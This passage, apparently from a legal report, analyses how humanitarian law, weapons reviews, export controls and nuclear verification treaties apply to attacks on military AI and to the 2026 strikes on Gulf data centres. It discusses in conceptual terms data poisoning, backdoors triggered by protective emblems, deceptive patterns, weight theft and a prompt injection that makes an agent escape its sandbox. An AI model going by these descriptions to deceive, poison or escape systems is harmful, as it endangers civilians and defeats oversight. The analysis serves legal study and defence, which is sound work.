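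An army that expects such tricks has an incentive to make its systems ignore protective signs or require more evidence before they hold fire. White and colleagues argue that this incentive would be very strong if the law allowed the tricks, and that the law must therefore forbid them. Price also warned in 2020 that armies might relax the standards in their weapons' programming, or give up systems that were better than soldiers at sparing civilians, but he thought changing the definition of perfidy was the wrong remedy.

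A ban gives law-abiding armies a reason not to develop these tricks and makes it possible to punish those who use them. It does not help an army facing an enemy that is willing to commit war crimes. That army has the most reason to make its weapons less likely to accept signs of protected status, so it needs a sign that is hard to fake.

### The ICRC's digital emblem

Since 2020, the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem that would mark the servers and networks of hospitals and humanitarian organisations as protected, in a form that software can read. *Microsoft backs Red Cross digital emblem initiative* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the aim as making these systems easier to recognise, verify and avoid. In 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

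The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the organisation chose the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) design after nearly four years of consultation. Anyone can copy an ordinary red cross, but ADEM relies on digital certificates, which let software check who vouched for the emblem. An attacker can't produce a valid certificate by searching for noise that fools a model. Kwik and Wiese therefore think a self-taught defence system would be extremely unlikely to fake one.

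The digital emblem project has moved from research towards use. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent encouraged the work by consensus, and NATO's cyber defence centre included ADEM in an exercise. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has set up a working group on it, according to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) reports that the ICRC launched the second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026. The legal work is less advanced, since the ICRC and states are still discussing how to bring the emblem into IHL. Until they settle this, a state accused of faking the emblem could dispute whether Article 38 applies.

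JusticeInfo's *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection* reports concerns that attackers could use the emblem to find poorly defended hospitals or claim it for their own operations. Certificates reduce the second risk but do not remove it, because a certificate shows who vouched for a system, not whether they were honest. An attacker could also break into a properly marked hospital server and operate from there. Seydtaghia, in *ICRC launches a digital emblem*, adds that nobody yet knows whether armies and hackers will respect the emblem.

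The digital emblem would not have stopped the convoy, because it marks computer systems, not vehicles. Engineers could perhaps build a similar certificate into the transponders of real ambulances and program weapons to disregard medical codes without one. But a weapon could not lawfully treat everything without a certificate as a target. The law protects civilians without an emblem, and wounded or surrendering soldiers will not be carrying certificates. To comply with the law, a weapon must still recognise these people by how they look and behave, which an attacker can fake.

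## Physical strikes on data centres

An army that can't fool an enemy's AI may try to destroy the computers that run it. Bombing a data centre is plainly an act of violence, so it counts as an attack under Article 49 and all the targeting rules apply. Those rules are hard to apply when the centre is commercial, because it may serve an army and thousands of civilian customers from the same rooms.

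### The Gulf strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against neighbouring states. On 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Another drone landed near an AWS centre in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS at first mentioned only falling "objects" (W.Media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*), but confirmed the next day that they were drones. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Iran's revenge*, that AWS listed structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

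AWS divides each region into at least three zones, so that if one fails the others can take over. Each zone is a group of data centres, located some distance from the other zones. Abuwasel (2026) explains in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the strikes defeated this design by disabling two of the UAE's three zones at once. The Record counted about 60 disrupted AWS services, and people in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps.

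A second Bahrain zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups.

The later attacks are less well documented. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the Bahrain centre, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed only a fire at a company it did not name. In July, the Guard claimed to have destroyed an Amazon centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but it-daily's *Iran Reports “Destruction” of AWS Data Center in Bahrain* found no independent confirmation at the time.

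Iranian state television said that the Guard had struck the data centres in March to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to Lawfare, Iran also argued that the US military used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The Guard described the April attack as retaliation for assassinations.

No public evidence shows that any military was using these buildings. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis of the strikes, notes that the United States generally requires cloud contractors to store its military data on US territory or on its own bases. It suggests that any military use of the Gulf centres was more likely to involve running AI than storing files, because a nearby computer responds faster.

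### When a data centre is a military objective

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a data centre is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran has not joined the Protocol, but the same test binds it as customary law.

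The data centre in the fifth example attack runs an army's targeting software alongside hospital records and bank payments. The software helps the army choose what to hit, so the building makes an effective contribution to military action through its use. A military contract alone would not be enough. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the US military, but that does not make every building they own a lawful target. The building would also not qualify if the army had trained its model there last year but had since moved it elsewhere.

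Ten days after the first strikes, an Iranian news agency listed American technology companies' offices, data centres and research facilities as legitimate targets. According to NDTV, Iran's military command said that its legitimate targets expand as the war becomes an "infrastructure war". This misstates the legal test, which depends on what each building does for the enemy's forces.

The second part of the test is harder to apply because cloud software rarely depends on one building. If the targeting tool can restart elsewhere within minutes, the attacker may gain very little. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) holds that lawyers must ignore such backups when they assess the advantage. Just Security agrees that backups don't prevent a data centre from being a military objective, but says they reduce the advantage an attacker can claim when weighing it against civilian harm. Just Security's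 approach is better because otherwise an attacker could use a few minutes' disruption to justify many civilian deaths.

Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is unsure what a building does must presume it is civilian. The attacker cannot lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what it does, although Iranian television gave roughly that reason for such a strike.

Lawyers differ over how firmly to condemn the March strikes. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security and Buzatu are more cautious, because nobody outside the companies and armed forces knows what was running in the buildings. That caution is reasonable, but Iran's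 stated reasons don't help its case, because retaliation is not a military advantage. Economic pressure on America's allies, which RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes as part of Iran's aim, is not one either.

### How much civilian harm the attacker must count

Once the targeting software makes the data centre a military objective, the dominant view is that this status covers the whole building, the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). States disagree about whether damage to the hospital's and bank's servers inside counts in the proportionality assessment. The American and Israeli view is that it doesn't, because a bomb can't hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The ICRC would count it, and would also expect the attacker to consider narrower methods, such as hacking the army's account or hitting only the hall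 that holds the army's servers.

Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable harm to people, including civilian staff in the building and patients at the hospital. UNIDIR notes, however, that an engineer could lose protection by participating directly in hostilities. If the hospital loses its records and a patient dies because a doctor gives them the wrong drug, the attacker must include that death if it was foreseeable.

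Mere inconvenience doesn't count under the law, so a frozen bank account normally doesn't, but severe hunger that results from it would. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function counts when it causes no physical harm. They also disagree about whether data is an object, and the answer determines whether the data that customers permanently lost in Bahrain counts.

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify its target, but it only has to count harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. Data centre operators rarely disclose whose services a particular building hosts, so an attacker may not know that a hospital depends on it. This secrecy helps protect customers from hackers, but it may also weaken their legal protection against physical strikes.

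Moffet and Travers argue for stricter limits, citing the rule against destroying objects indispensable to civilian survival, such as water supplies, which increasingly depend on software. Their argument could matter in the Gulf, where much of the drinking water comes from desalination plants, but it is weak if a plant can run without cloud services.

They also argue that even if an army is using a mixed data centre, a missile strike on it may be indiscriminate, because a missile cannot single out the army's servers. The passage they cite from the Tallinn Manual is about cyberattacks, where the attacker could have used a more focused method. If no such method exists, most lawyers would treat the damage as a question of proportionality, as they would for an office block with a military headquarters on one floor.

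### A lawful strike and an unlawful one

Suppose intelligence officers confirm that the enemy's targeting software runs in a data centre that also serves a hospital and a bank, and that no other site has enough spare capacity to take over. They also learn that the hospital keeps current copies of its records elsewhere. An offensive is under way, and losing the software would slow enemy strikes for several days. The army's hackers try to disable the software and fail, so the army bombs the building at night, when few staff are present. The strike would probably be lawful, even though the bank's customers can't make payments the next morning.

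Suppose an army knows only that a cloud company has a contract with the enemy's defence ministry, and it bombs the company's nearest building to frighten other firms out of military work. That is an attack on a civilian object, and the later discovery of a military server in the rubble would not make it lawful.

The same building could also be a military objective and still be unlawful to bomb. If it hosts targeting software that can switch to another region in ten minutes and the systems of a hospital that has no backup, a strike would interrupt the targeting for only ten minutes but may kill patients. This is plausible because an army can afford spare capacity that a small hospital cannot. In Bahrain, the customers who permanently lost data were those with no copy outside the region.

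### Data centres in countries outside the war

Neither the UAE nor Bahrain was at war with Iran before the bombardment. Just Security concludes that the bombardment itself started an armed conflict with each of them, so IHL governed the strikes on the data centres. The UN Charter separately governs whether Iran could lawfully use force against those countries at all, and a strike must satisfy both bodies of law.

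A data centre can be a military objective even when the right of self-defence does not justify a strike on it. An Israeli military unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. Those servers might have qualified as a military objective. But a state at war with Israel that bombed them would have used force against the Netherlands, and hosting another army's files would hardly amount to a Dutch armed attack that justified self-defence.

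The law of neutrality predates computers and gives only partial guidance. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land warfare makes neutral territory inviolable. It allows a neutral state to let warring armies use public telephone and telegraph lines, provided it treats both sides alike, but requires it to forbid purely military communications stations. A data centre that only relays messages resembles a telephone exchange, but one that runs targeting software for an army is harder to classify. UNIDIR warns that armies may feel compelled to strike such sites far from the fighting, which could draw new countries into a war.

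### Why Article 56 does not protect data centres

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack may release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Dams and dykes have a similar exception.

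Data centres are not on the list, which is closed. The reason for the rule doesn't fit them well either. A broken dam releases water that kills people downstream, whereas a broken data centre harms people by depriving them of a service. That harm can be just as deadly if the service controls a hospital or a water plant, but it varies between data centres and is much harder to predict.

Article 56 could still protect a data centre because of its location. The article also covers other military objectives at or near a dam or nuclear station if attacking them could release dangerous forces from the dam or station. It might therefore prohibit dropping a large bomb on a data centre built beside a reactor, although states should try to avoid placing military objectives there.

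Adding data centres to Article 56 would not have bound Iran, the United States or Israel, which are all outside the protocol. States could instead make a separate agreement, as India and Pakistan did for their nuclear installations. So far, governments have mostly issued condemnations. A UAE-led resolution at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, condemns attacks on telecommunications infrastructure in several Arab states, according to Gulf News' *Historic UAE-led resolution targets attacks on telecom infrastructure*. Such condemnations do not give data centres special legal status.

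### Immunity or separation

Just Security treats data centres as ordinary dual-use objects, to which the existing rules apply case by case. This avoids making data centres a safe place for armies to keep their software, but commanders must predict harm that spreads through systems they can't see. Civilians may be least protected when many services depend on one building.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, says that data centres should not be lawful targets. It also says that governments and companies must take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets, and so concedes that military use can change their status. Complete immunity would encourage armies to move their most valuable software into protected buildings, which would give their enemies a strong reason to ignore the rule.

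Moffet and Travers argue that states should physically separate civilian data centres from those that armies use. They derive this from the duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, and compare a mixed data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. Cloud companies already use software to separate customers, but this does not protect against fire or a collapsing roof.

Just Security describes three ways to reduce the mixing:

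- An army can run its own data centres. South Korea did so, and a North Korean attack on its military data centre in 2017 left civilian services unaffected.
- It can rent commercial equipment that stands apart from civilian servers, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon.
- If it must share a building, it can choose one that does not host critical civilian services such as health records or banking.

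The main objections to separating military from civilian computing are cost and capacity. Israel says commercial clouds give it computing power it could not otherwise obtain, and UNIDIR considers commercial providers the only ones currently able to operate at the scale modern armies need. The duty to take precautions applies only as far as is feasible, and a government can use that limit to defend sharing data centres with civilians. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation. It would be easier to demand that armies share buildings only with less critical customers, since this would not require every army to build its own cloud.

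Separation also makes the military site easier to identify and bomb, but the law gives an army no right to shield its systems by keeping them alongside civilian data such as hospital records. In practice, separation protects civilians only if the attacker knows about it and believes it. Iran struck the Gulf centres without publishing any evidence of military use, and an unverified assurance from Amazon or the Pentagon might not have prevented the strikes. Independent inspectors could make such an assurance more credible, but they would need access to buildings whose operators keep even their customer lists secret.

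Responsibility for taking precautions is unclear when one country's military uses a data centre in another country. If American forces used a data centre in Dubai, the UAE would control the site but might not know what ran there. The United States would know, but it would have no control over the civilians at risk. Amazon might know more than the UAE about who shares the servers, but IHL places the duty to take precautions on the parties to the conflict. UNIDIR therefore wants governments and cloud companies to agree in advance on who must do what.

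## Conventional weapons treaties, weapons reviews and export controls

Targeting law limits what an army may attack once it is at war, while arms control limits the weapons that states may build, keep or sell even before a war. Arms control treaties usually cover particular kinds of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers, and diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing whether to add autonomous weapons. They nearly always discuss AI as a weapon that might harm people, and rarely as a system that an enemy might deceive or corrupt.

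### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) discusses weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator intervening. According to the agenda in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed it to draft material for a treaty without agreeing that there should be one. The group worked on the task from 2024 to 2026.

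The group had addressed attacks on AI years earlier, in 2019, when it adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principle is voluntary, but it addresses these attacks more directly than anything in the draft that followed.

That draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention hacking, spoofing or enemy interference in its version of 18 December 2025. Some of its provisions might help indirectly:

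- States should test their weapons, including in realistic simulations of operational environments. Real enemies use deception, so a careful tester would include it. But a state that tested its drone only on unpainted trucks could also say it had complied.
- States should reduce "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". A poisoned dataset is biased on purpose, though not on the developer's purpose. The drafters were probably thinking of accidental bias.
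- States should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. A developer who unknowingly retrains a model on poisoned images has made such a modification but has no reason to think so.

The December draft also lacked a reliability requirement. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January consultation noticed that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. By the September session, predictability and reliability were back in the text, and delegates were debating how much of each to require. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Mexico wanted realistic simulations because combat is unpredictable, while the United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only when necessary.

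The British delegate also explained that engineers call a system traceable if they can reconstruct where its data came from and how it reached an output. She suggested that the text refer to explainability instead. For data poisoning, traceability is probably more useful than explainability, because a record of each image's origin could help an investigator find the planted ones.

One paragraph of the December draft touched on attacks on AI weapons. It said that states should not make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. A pattern that fools a weapon's recognition model is a countermeasure, so the paragraph treated preparing at least some attacks on AI as legitimate. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript,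 some delegations rejected the treaty-like word "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, in den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements lists human judgement and control, risk reduction over a weapon's whole life, and accountability, but not security against interference. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

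The agreed description of an autonomous weapon could still matter for attacks on AI. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this might include sensors and analytical software that are merely able to feed information to a weapon, and that states might then have to review them as parts of the weapon. On this reading, the army that faced the false medical convoy would have to review its surveillance AI as well as the system that controls its weapons. Sari is not sure that states intended this.

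### The Review Conference and an older protocol

The treaty's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and that states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL was enough.

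Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, writes that the number of states backing negotiations on the draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 in March. By November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

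The two extra years give states time to add the 2019 language on hacking and spoofing to the new instrument. This would be a modest request, since they have already agreed to that language. But it would bind only the state that fields the weapon. An enemy that deceived the weapon or poisoned its training data would not break any rule in the instrument.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, might restrict a few attacks on AI because it regulates booby-traps. These are devices or materials designed to kill or injure that work unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 takes the view that malware could qualify because function matters more than form, though it also records the view that only physical equipment counts. If malware can qualify, a backdoor that makes a sentry gun shoot its crew during a routine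 check could be a booby-trap. The protocol bans booby-traps associated with protective emblems, so using a red cross as the trigger would arguably be unlawful in itself. A backdoor that makes a drone overlook tanks would not be a booby-trap, because it isn't designed to kill or injure anyone.

### Resolutions, summits and the Political Declaration

Outside the CCW, states have discussed military AI more broadly, including systems that recommend targets without firing on them. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, in December 2024. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. That includes training, when poisoning happens, but the resolution adds no rule against poisoning. A separate General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 80/57, calls on CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to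 future negotiations". *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes UN discussions in 2026 as a new forum on military AI.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About sixty states endorsed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, which calls for safeguards against malfunctions and biased data, and for security measures to prevent irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI. These security measures could cover theft of model weights, although their aim is to protect everyone else from the stolen model. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its closing document, and the United States and China were not among them.

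The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, launched in 2023 and endorsed by more than fifty states, has the most useful wording. Its signatories should test the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI throughout a system's life, and should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Security would ordinarily include resistance to attack. But *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly describes the risk of accidents, from causes such as poor design, inadequate testing and users who do not understand a system's limits.

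Like the CCW draft, these documents mainly cover how states should look after their own AI. None includes a provision against deceiving or poisoning another state's AI. This is unsurprising because armies value deception, much of which is lawful, and a state gives up no options by promising to test its own systems.

### Testing a weapon against deception

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, government lawyers examine the design and test results, check for specific bans, and ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at military targets and limit its effects. They can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions.

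Article 36 does not mention deception, but lawyers generally understand it to require an assessment of the weapon's normal or expected use, and it is reasonable to expect an enemy to use tricks. Kwik's sentry guns, for example, mistake turtle figurines for rifles. A reviewer who never asks how easily someone could fool the guns can't really say whether they distinguish civilians from soldiers.

This argument has limits. States do not have to foresee every possible misuse of a weapon, and they already use weapons that an enemy can interfere with. Jamming can send a satellite-guided bomb off course and into a house, but few lawyers would call such bombs unlawful for that reason. Hardly any AI weapon could pass review if weapons had to be immune to deception.

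The better reading is that a state must test its weapon against known and likely forms of deception but need not show that the weapon is immune to deception. The reviewer should pay most attention to errors that endanger civilians. A drone that overlooks painted trucks is less effective, but a gun that fires at people carrying figurines may be unlawful to use in a town. The reviewer could approve the gun for an empty border strip and forbid its use near a market.

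The United States is outside the protocol, but its written policy on this point is more specific than Article 36. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons (annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2023) required tests showing that such weapons would work against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures. It also listed spoofing, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure. Ukraine's delegate said in the September talks that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

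States also disagree about how much the new CCW text should add to Article 36. Türkiye, another state outside the protocol, joined the consensus on the understanding that it would conduct legal reviews only as its own obligations required. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training datasets. Without such a requirement, allies would find it harder to check one another's data for poisoning.

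Testing is much less effective against poisoning than against deceptive patterns. Since backdoors rarely show up in tests, the rival in the poisoned dataset case could review the model diligently and still approve it. Reviewers would also have to ask where the training data came from and who could have changed it, and ask again after each update. In September, the chair changed the threshold for modifications from "substantially" to "material", a term British lawyers consider more familiar in weapons reviews. But a reviewer who looked only at average accuracy might see no material change in a poisoned update.

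### Whether a pattern or a poisoned dataset needs its own review

Article 36 could also apply to the attacker. Lawyers usually take "means of warfare" to include weapons and the equipment used with them, and "methods" to include the tactics for using them. A pattern designed to send an enemy missile into the enemy's own barracks is meant to kill people, so it seems to warrant review even if it is only printed on cloth. Armies do not ordinarily treat camouflage paint as a weapon, and requiring a legal review of every ordinary camouflage material would be excessive.

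The Tallinn Manual 2.0 makes a similar distinction for software. It defines a cyber weapon as one used, designed or intended to be used to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. By that definition, a poisoned dataset that makes a targeting model overlook tanks is not a weapon, but one that makes it attack friendly troops probably is. Both could still be methods of warfare, because planning to defeat enemy targeting models by corrupting their data is a tactic. "Method" is therefore the better basis for requiring a review. The review could be very short for a pattern that only hides a truck.

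A state can also avoid the dispute by reviewing more than weapons. A 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal reviews of cyber capabilities, which it defined as devices or software payloads meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's systems or data, among other effects. It excluded tools used solely to gain access for collecting data. The requirement would therefore have covered malware for sabotaging a training run but not a tool used only to steal a model's weights. Poisoned images serve the same purpose as that malware, but they are not devices or software payloads in the ordinary sense.

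A reviewer assessing a poisoned dataset should look closely at who else might use it. The reviewer might reject a plan to upload the poisoned images to a public collection but approve placing them in one contractor's private files.

Unlike most IHL rules, Article 36 applies while a state is still studying or developing a weapon, usually in peacetime. It could therefore make a government consider the consequences of poisoning before any war, which is the period that worries White. An intelligence service could argue that its covert operations are not warfare, but that argument is weak if the service designed the images to make a weapon fail in combat. The greater difficulty is that states review their own weapons, mostly in secret, so outsiders would rarely know a review had taken place, let alone be able to challenge it.

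### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls could make tools for attacking AI harder to obtain. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree on lists of military and dual-use goods, and each then requires export licences for them under its own law. The arrangement is not a treaty. Its members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan and Russia, but not China.

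In 2013, the members added controls related to "intrusion software". To meet this definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxes that isolate a program from the rest of the computer. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that it runs instructions from outside. The controls cover systems specially designed to create, command or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

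The table applies this definition to tools for attacking models.

| What the tool does | Does the 2013 control cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers malware that steals weights | Yes | The malware evades security and extracts data |
| Delivers malware that alters a training run | Yes | The malware evades security and changes data |
| Computes deceptive patterns for vehicles | No | A picture is not software |
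| Produces poisoned training images | No | The images are data, and the developer downloads them willingly |
| Copies a model's behaviour by querying it | Probably not | It uses the model's ordinary interface |
| Writes prompt injections | Unclear | It depends on whether the hidden text is software |

The part about running outside instructions sounds a lot like prompt injection, but the hidden sentence must first count as software. The Wassenaar lists define software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or convert into executable form. A line of English in an email stretches that definition, even though a language model may act on it. The sentence must also be designed to evade a monitoring tool or defeat a protective countermeasure. An injection that makes an AI agent break out of its sandbox would be the most likely to qualify.

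The arrangement's munitions list may cover more, because in 2019 the members added software specially designed for military offensive cyber operations, including software that degrades or disrupts listed military equipment. A program that computes a paint pattern to hide a truck from a military drone's recognition model might qualify, if computing the pattern counts as part of a cyber operation, but the paint itself would not.

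Even a perfectly drafted control would restrict only exports. The intelligence service in the poisoned dataset case could make its own tools and upload the images without needing a licence for any equipment.

### The cost to defensive research

The 2013 controls also affected people who find and fix security flaws. A researcher who explained to a foreign company how an attack on its product worked could be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls in 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Also in 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. In 2017, Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents.

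Controls on tools for attacking models could be more damaging, because defenders rely heavily on attacks to test their defences. In the 250-document poisoning experiment, for example, researchers from British institutes worked with researchers from Anthropic, an American company. A control on poisoning techniques might have required them to get licences before sharing unpublished methods. The 2017 exemptions might not have helped, because the researchers were running an experiment rather than reporting a flaw in a particular product.

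Wassenaar does not control software and technology already in the public domain. This exemption protects published research, but it also covers much that attackers can use. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, is free to download and includes methods for evasion, poisoning and model extraction. A new control could therefore require a company to get a licence before privately testing a foreign hospital's model, while leaving these methods available to an attacker.

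A narrow control would do less harm. Members could restrict tools specially designed to attack military models and exempt testing done with the owner's permission. Some tools would still be hard to classify, because a program that finds patterns to fool a delivery robot's camera may work just as well on a military drone's.

### The need for consensus

Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia can block any addition to the lists. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the members have struggled to agree on significant new controls. Several, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, have responded with similar national controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. They could do the same for tools that attack AI, but buyers could still get such tools from suppliers in Russia or China.

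National rules can also help protect AI models from theft. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that placed export controls on the unpublished weights of the most powerful models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. The rule's main aim was to keep advanced AI from rivals such as China. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

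## Nuclear agreements and AI in nuclear command and warning

Nuclear agreements mostly regulate things that another state can count. New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, depends on inspectors who account for uranium and plutonium.

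An attack on software doesn't change these numbers. If someone feeds false data to a warning centre's AI, as in the sixth example attack, each side still has as many warheads as before. New START's limits did not cover the computers that control nuclear weapons or warn of an attack, and the treaty let each side modernise its forces. Its closest provision to a protection for AI was a promise about satellites.

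### The promise not to interfere

National technical means are the satellites and other sensors that a state uses to check whether another state is keeping a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the United States and Russia collect most of the information they need this way.

The promise dates from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Both required each side to use its national technical means of verification consistently with international law. In return, neither side could interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" to impede verification. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent that spying from space was acceptable for verification, because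 neither government could otherwise trust the limits.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but later treaties retained the promise. Article X of New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, repeated it without the word "deliberate". The article specifically banned concealment at test ranges but exempted concealment practices at bases for intercontinental missiles.

### Fooling the software that reads satellite images

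Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI software to find missile launchers in satellite images, and the other side fools the software. Article X does not mention such software or define national technical means, so whether this would have broken the promise has to be inferred from the wording.

If a launcher carries a pattern that makes the model miss it, the pattern looks most like concealment. The launcher's owner could object that the pattern hides nothing, since anyone looking at the image would see a launcher. But the article forbade measures that "impede" verification, and a measure can impede verification without preventing it. If analysts examine only the images that the software flags, the pattern impedes verification.

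Poisoning the model's training data looks more like interference, if the software counts as part of the national technical means. A 1991 State Department summary, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, gives satellites as the example, and a poisoned model leaves the satellite itself working. The broader reading, which includes the software, seems better because the article's stated purpose was to ensure verification, and a satellite whose images are always misread is little more useful for verification than a blinded one. The promise covered only means of verification, so it would not have protected a model used solely to pick wartime targets.

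The table applies these readings to five ways of misleading the agency.

| What the other side does | Interference? | Concealment? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks a ground station and erases launchers from the images | Yes | Probably |
| Poisons the image-reading model's training data | Yes, on the broader reading | Probably not |
| Paints a launcher at a test range so that the model misses it | Probably not | Probably |
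| Paints a launcher at an intercontinental missile base | Probably not | Probably not, because of the exemption |
| Paints a lorry so that the model counts it as a launcher | Unclear | No, because it hides nothing |

A state would have had trouble enforcing any of this, because to complain it would have had to reveal how it reads its images, and the other side could have blamed the mistakes on a bad model. New START did, however, set up a commission where the two governments could raise such disputes.

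### What ended in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had used its only permitted extension in 2021, and Russia had suspended inspections in 2023. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States did not respond before the treaty lapsed. Accepting the offer would probably not have kept Article X in force, since it covered only the numerical limits.

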